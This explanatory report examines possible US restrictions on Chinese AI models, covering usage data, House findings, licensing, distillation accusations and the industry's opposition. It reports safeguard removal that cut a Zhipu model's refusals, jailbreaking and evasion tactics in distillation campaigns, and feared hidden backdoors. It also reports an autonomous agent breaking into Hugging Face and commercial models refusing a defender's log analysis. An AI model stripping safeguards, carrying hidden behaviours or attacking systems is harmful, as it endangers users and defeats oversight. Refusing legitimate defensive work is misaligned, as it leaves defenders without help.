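# Will the United States ban Chinese AI models, and how are company legal departments responding?

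## What Chinese AI models are and what a ban could mean

Chinese AI models are large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, made by companies based in China. Many American businesses use them, mainly because they cost less than the leading American systems and do much ordinary work well enough. As of early December 2026, no US law bars private companies in general from using them. But officials and members of Congress have considered several kinds of restrictions, and some company lawyers have already prohibited the models.

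Chinese AI models drew wide public attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released a model called R1. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts how R1's performance and efficiency shocked investors, and how the American chip maker Nvidia then lost more market value in a day than any company before it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (CNAS, 2026). The four that come up most often in American business are Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models; DeepSeek, whose models carry its own name; Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that makes Kimi; and Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, trades abroad as Z.ai and makes GLM. The ranking of Chinese developers shifts within months, so a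 rule that named today's leaders would soon need revising.

Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as of January 2026. The two had the same score on a composite index of ability, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. A token is the unit of text that developers bill by, either a word or part of one.

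### Weights, licences and derivatives

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until they turn an input into a useful output. Kimi K2 has about a trillion of them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can use the model only through channels the developer approves. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are closed. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, as do some American companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Anyone can download, run and usually modify these open-weight models.

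People often call these models "open source", which overstates what the public gets. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the description of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A company that downloads Qwen can run and alter it but can't look up what Alibaba trained it on.

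Chinese models come with licences whose terms vary. Meinhardt and colleagues report that terms loosened between 2024 and 2025. Alibaba had restricted some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek had limited large-scale commercial use of V3, but they released Qwen3 and R1 under the standard Apache 2.0 and MIT licences respectively, which permit almost any use. Some terms have since tightened again. After a seven-month joint investigation in 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China reported that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, warns of clauses that forbid using a model or its outputs to build a competing one. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, its own Seth Hays objects to vaguer wording in a Tencent licence,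 which prohibits uses that disrespect the "social ethics and moral standards" of other countries. Hays adds that Chinese courts would hear any dispute over the licence.

A derivative model is made by further training or otherwise modifying an open-weight model. Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models. Some derivatives are well-known American products. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model inside its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. Cognition, another American coding company, appears to have built an agent on a Zhipu model. ThePrint reports that users posted their suspicions online and Zhipu seemed to confirm them. A customer looking at the finished product may have no way to tell where its underlying weights came from. Many Chinese labs, in turn, began by building on Meta's Llama. Any ban therefore has to define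 how much of a model's development must be Chinese for the model to count as Chinese.

### Three ways to use a model, and where the data goes

The quickest way to use a Chinese model is through the developer's own app or programming interface. This sends everything the user types, and every document or customer record a company's software attaches, to servers the developer controls. DeepSeek sends this data to China, as the House select committee concluded in April 2025 (Gizmodo, *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a "Profound Threat"*).

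An American company can instead rent access from a US cloud host that has downloaded the weights and runs them in its own data centers. The prompts go to the host, under a contract with the host, and the Chinese developer need not receive them. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent, told Reuters that its Chinese models run "only through approved U.S.-based service providers" (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Cooley notes that such hosts may offer contractual protections and established security controls, but that using one adds another vendor to vet. OpenRouter, an American marketplace that gives developers one connection to hundreds of models, often has several providers competing to serve the same model, so where a prompt goes depends on which provider handles it.

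The last route is self-hosting, in which the company runs the weights on servers it owns or rents. This appeals to firms with trade secrets or regulated data because prompts can stay entirely inside systems the company controls. But the company has to secure the system, control access to it and filter its outputs itself, and it may have nobody to indemnify it if an output infringes a copyright or causes harm.

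These routes determine where the data goes, but they don't change the model's weights. Whether the weights themselves are dangerous is a separate dispute.

### A ladder of restrictions

"Ban" has meant different things in this debate. In 2025, the House select committee proposed stopping federal agencies and their contractors from buying Chinese models, which would not restrict most companies. Hays wants lawmakers to consider limiting the use of certain Chinese licences. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", which could mean almost any measure. Sorting the possible measures by how much private choice each one removes makes them easier to compare.

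| Rung | What the government would do | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning | Publish a risk assessment or advisory | Nobody; companies draw their own conclusions |
| Disclosure duty | Make companies state publicly that they use a Chinese model | Users, who could carry on using it |
| Purchasing ban | Stop government bodies from buying or using the models | Agencies |
| Contractor ban | Forbid government suppliers to use the models, in government work or altogether | Companies that sell to the government |
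| Hosting ban | Forbid US cloud companies and marketplaces to offer the models | Hosts, and customers who rely on them |
| Single-developer ban | Forbid private use of one named company's models | Every user of that developer |
| General ban | Forbid all private use, self-hosted copies included | Everyone |

This ranking is approximate because each measure would affect some users more than others. A hosting ban would hurt a small firm with no servers much more than a bank that already keeps a copy of Qwen in its data center. A ban on DeepSeek alone would severely affect DeepSeek's users, many of whom would switch to Kimi. The reach of a hosting ban, and of any measure ranked above it, also depends on whether it covers derivatives.

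The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so anyone who wants to export US-controlled items to Zhipu needs a licence. People sometimes mistake the listing for a ban, but it does not in itself forbid an American company to run Zhipu's GLM models.

As of early December 2026, the US government had adopted only some of the milder measures. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had issued a joint warning in September. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a disclosure requirement, but none existed. Federal agencies were under orders to remove DeepSeek, but the government had not stopped using Chinese models altogether. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. It is harder to say whether contractors were restricted,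 because conditions on what the government buys can pass to suppliers through their contracts. The government had not adopted any of the stricter measures, which are a ban on hosting Chinese models, a ban on private use of a single developer's models, and a general ban.

### How widely American companies use them

How much disruption a ban would cause depends on how widely Chinese models are used. A company can run an open-weight model on any sufficiently powerful machine without telling anyone, so, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, no central source records all of this use. The House committees, which could demand documents, also found that the models are widely used and that much of the use is hard to track. The few available measures are partial and differ by a factor of ten or more, largely because they count different things.

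The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, which publishes how many tokens each model processes. A July 2026 chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, put Chinese models at about 58% of American companies' usage on the platform. Their share had reached 63% in the first week of that month, up from under 10% in early 2025. A lower July figure of 46% for US enterprise traffic deserves less weight because it comes from a minor technology site (Pritchard (2026), in *Chinese AI Models*).

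Weekly totals for all OpenRouter users, American or not, fall in the same range. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens, or 48%, in the week of September 7. Their share was 50% in the week of October 5, based on figures in Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times. It was 53% in the week to November 22, based on figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models held the top three places for October as a whole.

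These weekly shares are probably too low. In the October week, the Chinese and American totals added up to about 106 trillion of 172 trillion tokens, and models from other countries can hardly account for the remaining 66 trillion. The most likely explanation is that the national totals include only the top-ranked models. OpenRouter's annual review, *State of AI 2026* (2026), also suggests that the shares are too low. It reports that open-weight models from all countries handled 78% of tokens in the week of November 23, up from 31% a year earlier.

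Tokens are an imperfect measure of use, however. AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November. They often reprocess their earlier work, and their average request in October was 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. Developers have good reason to use the cheapest adequate model for this work. When measured by spending, closed models lead instead, with nearly three-quarters of the platform's total. OpenRouter is also only one marketplace, so its data excludes a bank that buys directly from Anthropic or a manufacturer that runs Qwen on its own machines.

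The best evidence on larger businesses is a survey of nearly 400 American corporate decision-makers, which the polling company Morning Consult conducted in September 2026 for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo's *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models accounted for 19% of usage, up from 11% a year before, but only 4% of spending. The Chinese business reporter 岳 (2026) gives more figures from the same study in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Open models cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens and closed ones about 70 cents, and at those prices 19% of tokens works out to roughly 4% of spending. Chinese models accounted for 89% of open-model spending, with Kimi at 61%, DeepSeek at 15%, GLM at 11% and Qwen at 3%. Llama, the most popular American open model, had 7%.

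The widely reported 89% is a share of open-model spending, which is a small part of the market, so Chinese models receive about 3.6% of what American enterprises spend on AI models. They would account for about 17% of enterprise tokens if their share of open-model tokens were also 89%, but that is a guess. Menlo has an interest in how the market looks because it invests in Anthropic, whose closed models lead the same survey. But spending records from Ramp, a business payments company, also show modest use. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for platforms serving open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. That figure counts paying firms regardless of how much they spend, includes users of non-Chinese open models, and misses companies that host the models themselves.

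Download counts are older and a less precise measure of use. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of new derivative models on the site were built on Chinese base models. These figures are worldwide, and a download may lead to a widely used product or an abandoned experiment. They show which models developers like to build on but are weak evidence of how much American companies depend on them.

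Hays repeats an estimate by Silicon Valley venture capitalists that 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese models. The figure comes from a remark by one of them, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, whom The Economist quoted on the companies in his field of investment. *On China's open source AI trajectory*, in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes him as saying, "I'd say 80% chance [they are] using a Chinese open-source model." This is an investor's sense of the odds, not a survey result, and its meaning depends on whom the bracketed "they" refers to. If it means all start-ups, the figure is far out of line with the spending data. If it means start-ups that have already chosen an open model, the figure is consistent with Menlo's 89%, and the share of all start-ups using Chinese models would be much smaller.

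## The case for restricting Chinese models

The fullest official argument for restrictions is "Beijing's AI Playbook", a 50-page report that the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China released on November 20, 2026. The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny, quoted the committees' description of the three as "illustrative, not exhaustive" and found no accusation that any of them had broken a law.

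The chairmen fear that the United States is about to repeat the expensive mistake it made with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and later with drones from DJI. These products sold well in America because they were cheap and did the job. Despite early warnings, the government restricted them only when they were already hard to remove. The chairmen think AI models could be worse, because anyone can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

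### The five findings

The first finding is that American use of Chinese models is widespread and hard to track. The committees put Chinese models at 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year, more than double their share for the year to August 2025, though the two counts may use different methods. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another customized Qwen model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. As IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out, spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how much companies use the models, so the small Chinese share of AI spending shouldn't be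 too reassuring.

The second finding is that companies choose these models because they cost little, users can customize them, and they perform nearly as well as the best closed systems. The top American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. American alternatives include Nemotron, from Nvidia, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, but the chairmen complain that none matches the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility.

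Third, the committees concluded that much of the apparent Chinese progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. They added that American companies help by selling labeled training data to Chinese labs, a trade that Forbes put at about $500 million a year.

The committees' fourth finding is that Beijing uses open-weight releases to make other countries dependent. They cite a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote approvingly of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is decent evidence that the Chinese government wants the influence and that some people close to it are thinking about lock-in. It doesn't establish that DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes its weights on the government's instructions.

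The committees also found that the risks are growing as the models improve. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber operations. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, without human help. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The committees also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October by an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

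These are serious dangers, but they only weakly support restrictions on American users. The weights are already public, and barring Airbnb from using a Chinese model in its customer service assistant would not have stopped a thief in South Korea. The fifth finding is more relevant to ordinary companies because it cites research reporting that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive topic.

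### What the committees want

The report's 12 recommendations come under five headings: build the American alternative, know what is running, share threat information and strengthen defenses, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules and work with allies.

Several of the chairmen's proposals would help buyers or American developers without prohibiting anything. The chairmen want the government to use American open-weight developers' products and give those developers access to federal computing resources, according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. They also want a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A company buying Cursor could then see that Composer 2 contains a version of Kimi. Another proposal is to evaluate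 Chinese models systematically.

The committees propose narrower restrictions than the report's tone might suggest. They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a limited waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. On the ladder, the federal restrictions are a purchasing ban and the milder form of a contractor ban, which covers a supplier's government work but not its other business. The bill of materials resembles a disclosure duty, but it would inform buyers and not necessarily the public. The infrastructure rule doesn't match any rung exactly, because it would restrict private companies in only some of what they do. An electric utility, for example, might have to keep Qwen away from its grid controls but still be free to use it for drafting customer emails.

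The Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China in its headline of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Published accounts of the recommendations do not describe a hosting ban, a single-developer ban or a general ban, and Airbnb could keep its assistant under everything they do describe.

### How cheap models could create dependence

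The dependence argument starts with price. Leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, and the committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power help them keep charging less than American developers can. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

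Low prices lead to wide adoption. Luong describes a loop in which more users produce more improvements, which attract more users. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, expects the spread of agents to make cost matter even more.

A model becomes hard to replace when a company builds its systems around it. The company may train the model further on its own data, write and test prompts that suit it, and connect it to other software. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months. Anysphere would probably find it harder, since it would need a new base model for Composer 2 and would have to repeat much of the training.

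At that point the supplier can change the terms. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in August 2026 by Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, describes one example in the licence for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. A company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a "separate agreement" with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. The Chinese government could also limit supply. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to a ban on public release. In October Beijing announced draft export controls on AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that China still allowed the open release of a model as capable as K3, according to the Jamestown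 Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

An American company that relied on the models would then have to pay more, fall behind or remove them. To warn about removal, the chairmen cite the $5 billion program that Congress funded to "rip and replace" Huawei and ZTE equipment.

The evidence for entrenchment is the weakest part of this argument. DoorDash also said that it could move most of its other uses off Chinese models almost immediately, which is far easier than removing radios from cell towers. A company also keeps the weights it has downloaded, so Airbnb's assistant would still work if Moonshot changed its licence or Beijing cut off foreign access, although Airbnb might miss out on later versions. Chinese developers have so far struggled to profit from their foreign users, and MERICS notes that the platforms hosting the models often take the profits instead.

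The argument is stronger for the country as a whole than for any one company. A single company can switch models if a good alternative exists. Switching would become much less attractive if subsidized Chinese models drove American open-weight developers out of the market. This is a strong reason to support American developers, but a weaker reason to stop companies from using Qwen in the meantime.

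### What Chinese law can require

Another argument for restrictions is that a Chinese developer may be unable to refuse its own government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. On this view, it matters little whether Moonshot's managers are trustworthy or have been caught doing something wrong. The US Commerce Department used similar reasoning in June 2024 when it banned software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The department considered the risk unacceptable, however well the product worked, because Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services and its software had privileged access to customers' computers.

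The most direct concern about Chinese AI models is that Chinese apps send user data to servers in China, where the state could demand it. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, compares this to the problem that drove the debate over TikTok. The argument is strong for these apps, but the committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk.

Chinese law also affects what a model will say. Developers must satisfy China's internet regulator that a model meets strict content rules before they offer it to the Chinese public. The select committee investigated DeepSeek in 2025 and concluded that the company covertly manipulates its results to match Communist Party propaganda "as required by Chinese law", according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. If a developer trains a model to follow such rules, the effects can remain in its weights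 wherever it runs.

The most worrying possibility is that Chinese officials could order a developer to train a hidden, harmful behavior into a model before its release. The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such behavior. But the comparison with Kaspersky is weaker here, because antivirus software receives frequent updates from its maker, while a file of weights doesn't change until the user replaces it. The government would have to plan the sabotage in advance, without knowing who would download the model or how they would modify it.

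The committees also looked for links to the Chinese military. They found a July tender that required DeepSeek for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility, and a separate project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. This is good evidence that the Chinese military values the models, but not that the developers cooperated with it, because anyone can download open weights.

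### The distillation dispute

To distill a rival's model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The new model can pick up abilities that were expensive for the rival to develop. Distillation is a common, legitimate technique that labs use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling other companies' models in breach of those companies' terms, often through disguised accounts.

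In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a memo to the House select committee, which in 2025 had judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation.

The government then took up the labs' complaint. In testimony to the select committee in April, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, described an "illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities" and urged Congress to act decisively. A week later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, sent federal agency heads a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios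 accused these actors of hiding behind proxy accounts and jailbreaking models, or tricking the models into breaking their own rules. The State Department also asked its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, in a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, the Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

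The most detailed official account came on September 8, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens, over millions of requests, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They accused DeepSeek of targeting reasoning abilities to train R1 and V3. The advisory also lists the American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

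The agencies said the companies avoided detection by spreading requests across official interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that strip out information about the user. The companies also bought access through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When an American lab blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. Some campaigns tried to extract a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, which is especially useful for teaching another model to reason.

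This level of detail makes the general accusation credible. The agencies were less definite about the Chinese state, saying only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls well short of alleging government direction. They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Developers train a large model from scratch on trillions of tokens, so the billions from distillation can't have supplied most of the training text. Distillation could still have mattered a great deal in the later stages of training, when a relatively small set of good examples can sharply improve a model's reasoning or coding.

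The accusation about Kimi K3 is more specific and more doubtful. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models. Kratsios said that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 and obtained advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP" and warned of sanctions on Chinese companies that engage in such distillation.

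Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model and credited its own innovations. A developer can learn from another model only if it collects that model's answers before its own training ends. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded from the dates that "Fable 5 likely had no impact as a distillation teacher", as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts. This is a good reason to doubt Kratsios's claim about Fable 5, but it would not clear Moonshot of using earlier American models, and the September advisory accuses the company of distillation more generally.

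Even if the accusations are true, a ban may be the wrong remedy. The same article calls it "a clear abuse" to use national security powers to enforce a private company's intellectual property rights. It argues that a lab with a complaint should go to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that investigates unfair imports, including those involving stolen trade secrets. The commission can bar infringing goods from the country or order sellers to stop. The accuser would also have to produce evidence, and Moonshot could respond to it.

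That route has its own problems. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers physical goods but not files sent electronically, and most people obtain model weights by downloading them. A lab that relied on trade-secret law would also have to explain how answers it sold to customers were secret. These difficulties help explain why the labs and their supporters turned to the government. But a ban on use would punish the Chinese developers only indirectly. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen, so losing access to it would hurt Airbnb more than Alibaba. Sanctions or tighter chip controls would target the companies accused of the distillation.

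### Testing before restricting

The August article in Just Security that describes K3's licence proposes a policy between banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department and wrote a threat assessment of Chinese AI for CNAS, considers the dangers real but expects a hasty ban to fail. The government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

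The plan begins with faster public testing. CAISI has published several critical reports on Chinese models, but its work has been slow and sporadic. The author recalls that it tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. CAISI's joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of Kimi K3 showed that governments could publish results within days. The author estimates that a robust testing operation would cost $60 million a year.

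NIST would then work with American developers on standards for a trustworthy model. These would measure how easily an attacker can jailbreak a model or hijack an agent built on it, whether it contains backdoors, and how closely its answers follow the ideology of a foreign adversary. NIST can't make such standards binding, but customers and agencies can by requiring them. Its guidance on protecting sensitive government information was once voluntary and is now a condition of defense contracts. Cloud companies would be the main targets. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, and it now says in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

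Restrictions would come last. Commerce could use its ICTS powers to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese developers' services. It could restrict a single developer, as it did with Kaspersky, or a whole category of models, as it did with Chinese connected cars. The government would use the test results to help decide which models, developers and uses to cover, and as evidence in court. Meanwhile, the United States would tighten chip controls and sanction companies that distill American models.

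This plan is more cautious than an immediate ban, but it could lead to stricter restrictions than anything the House committees are known to have requested, because it considers bans both on hosting and on individual developers. The proposed standards would apply equally to American and foreign models, yet the author says that no Chinese model would come close to passing on present evidence. The ideological test would be especially hard for a developer that also has to satisfy Beijing's content rules. The plan's effect would depend largely on how the standards treated derivatives. If an American company could retrain Qwen to remove the propaganda and fix its security weaknesses, then submit the new version for testing, the plan would work as a safety rule that some Chinese-based models could meet. The tests would only delay a ban if Chinese origin alone were enough to fail a model.

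## The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban argue that the government would be wrong to stop American companies from using Chinese models, and that a ban wouldn't work because anyone can copy the weights. These claims are in tension, because a ban that nobody obeyed would do start-ups little harm.

### The letters of July 2026

On July 20, 2026, four days after Kimi K3's release, Axios reported that the Trump administration had revived an earlier push against Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation", but the industry took them seriously enough to organize.

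Start-ups were the first to object. On July 22, Y Combinator, which funds and trains young companies, and 178 other founders and companies appealed to the administration through the newly formed Little Tech Association. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The signatories wanted to keep using models that the rest of the world could already download, and they accepted "proportionate safeguards".

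Larger companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell, Meta and Palantir, published their own letter on July 24. Greenberg, a writer for the news site Digit, counted 25 original signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google endorsed the letter on social media, and both companies later signed it, as did Amazon and SpaceX. By August 3, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which both use Chinese models.

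The July 24 letter never mentions China. It defends open weights in general, although the administration had no objection to American open models. The benefits it lists, such as lower costs and more control over data, come with any good open-weight model. These benefits count against a ban on Chinese models only to the extent that American models can't provide them.

Anthropic is the most prominent company that didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban in a July 27 statement, calling it protectionist and beside the point. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for conquest or repression, and he argues that American businesses' use of Chinese models has no bearing on that. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but thinks the culprits "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Anthropic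 instead supports keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

On December 2, twelve days after the House committees published their report, the Business Software Alliance, which represents enterprise software companies, renewed the industry's appeal to lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, had made the argument at more length in August in the group's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). She wants companies to be free to match each task to a suitable model, and federal buyers to judge systems on performance, security and fitness for purpose. She also asks the government for guidance on checking where a model came from and whether anyone has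 tampered with it, which is close to something the House committees want.

### Competition and cost

The start-ups argue that a ban would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. They wrote in their letter that cutting off foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence" that their competitors abroad wouldn't face. The letter cites a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. That figure covers open models from every country, but Chinese models dominate American spending on open models, so many of these founders probably use them.

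David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House from outside government, made a harsher accusation. He said the leading closed labs were a duopoly by revenue and wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The labs would gain from a ban, but there is little evidence that they asked for one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models, but curbs can mean less than a ban. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and OpenAI signed the July 24 letter. Both labs had, however, accused Chinese developers of distillation, and *Regulate, Don't Ban*, an article in Just Security, treats Anthropic's position on distillation as an indirect way of eliminating its open-source competitors.

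Chinese models can be far cheaper than American ones. In July DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. Few companies would face that whole difference under a ban, because they wouldn't use Anthropic's most expensive model for work that DeepSeek can do. Coinbase's experience is a better guide to what companies save. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that using models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half even as it used far more tokens.

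By a rough estimate from Menlo's survey figures, moving all the Chinese models' work to closed models would raise larger American businesses' total AI spending by only about 16%. That work would become more than five times as expensive at the survey's average prices, but it now accounts for very little of these businesses' AI spending. The increase would be smaller if companies moved to American open models, and larger if closed developers raised their prices once the cheap competition had gone.

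A 16% increase would be tolerable for a bank but could be serious for a start-up that spends most of its money on AI. Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, was probably exaggerating when he predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die". Lindy, a start-up that makes an AI assistant, recently replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money, according to the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. The switch shows how much founders value the savings, but also that a start-up can change models and survive. A ban would be more dangerous for companies that have built their product by retraining the weights of Chinese models.

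Nearly everyone in this debate has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and those models could become more important to its sales as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Replit, a coding platform that signed the July 24 letter, builds on other companies' models and would welcome what its president called "some price pressure". Y Combinator and Sacks invest in start-ups. Anthropic competes with the free models whose dangers it emphasizes. OpenAI's interests are mixed, because a ban would send it customers but also set a precedent for the government to decide which models can be sold. In June, the administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

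### Even-handed rules

JP Schnapper-Casteras, general counsel of a venture capital firm, argues in an article for the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, that federal law should treat technologies even-handedly and that regulators should focus on "conduct, not code". The government can already prosecute trade-secret theft, enforce rules against credential fraud, restrict access to advanced chips and decline to buy Chinese models for its own use. Schnapper-Casteras compares the alarm over Chinese models to the alarm over strong encryption in the 1990s and over Linux, the free operating system that Microsoft's chief executive associated with communism in 2000.

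This comparison is only partly convincing. Officials feared encryption because of what any user might do with it, while much of their concern about Kimi is that its developer answers to the Chinese government. Federal law often treats suppliers differently depending on who controls them. But critics can fairly object that banning a Chinese model for a danger that American models share would treat the two unequally.

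An incident in July gave opponents of a ban an example of a Chinese model's usefulness. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset and took many thousands of actions over a weekend. The security team first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models through commercial services. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The log, including the credentials it mentioned, never left the company's systems.

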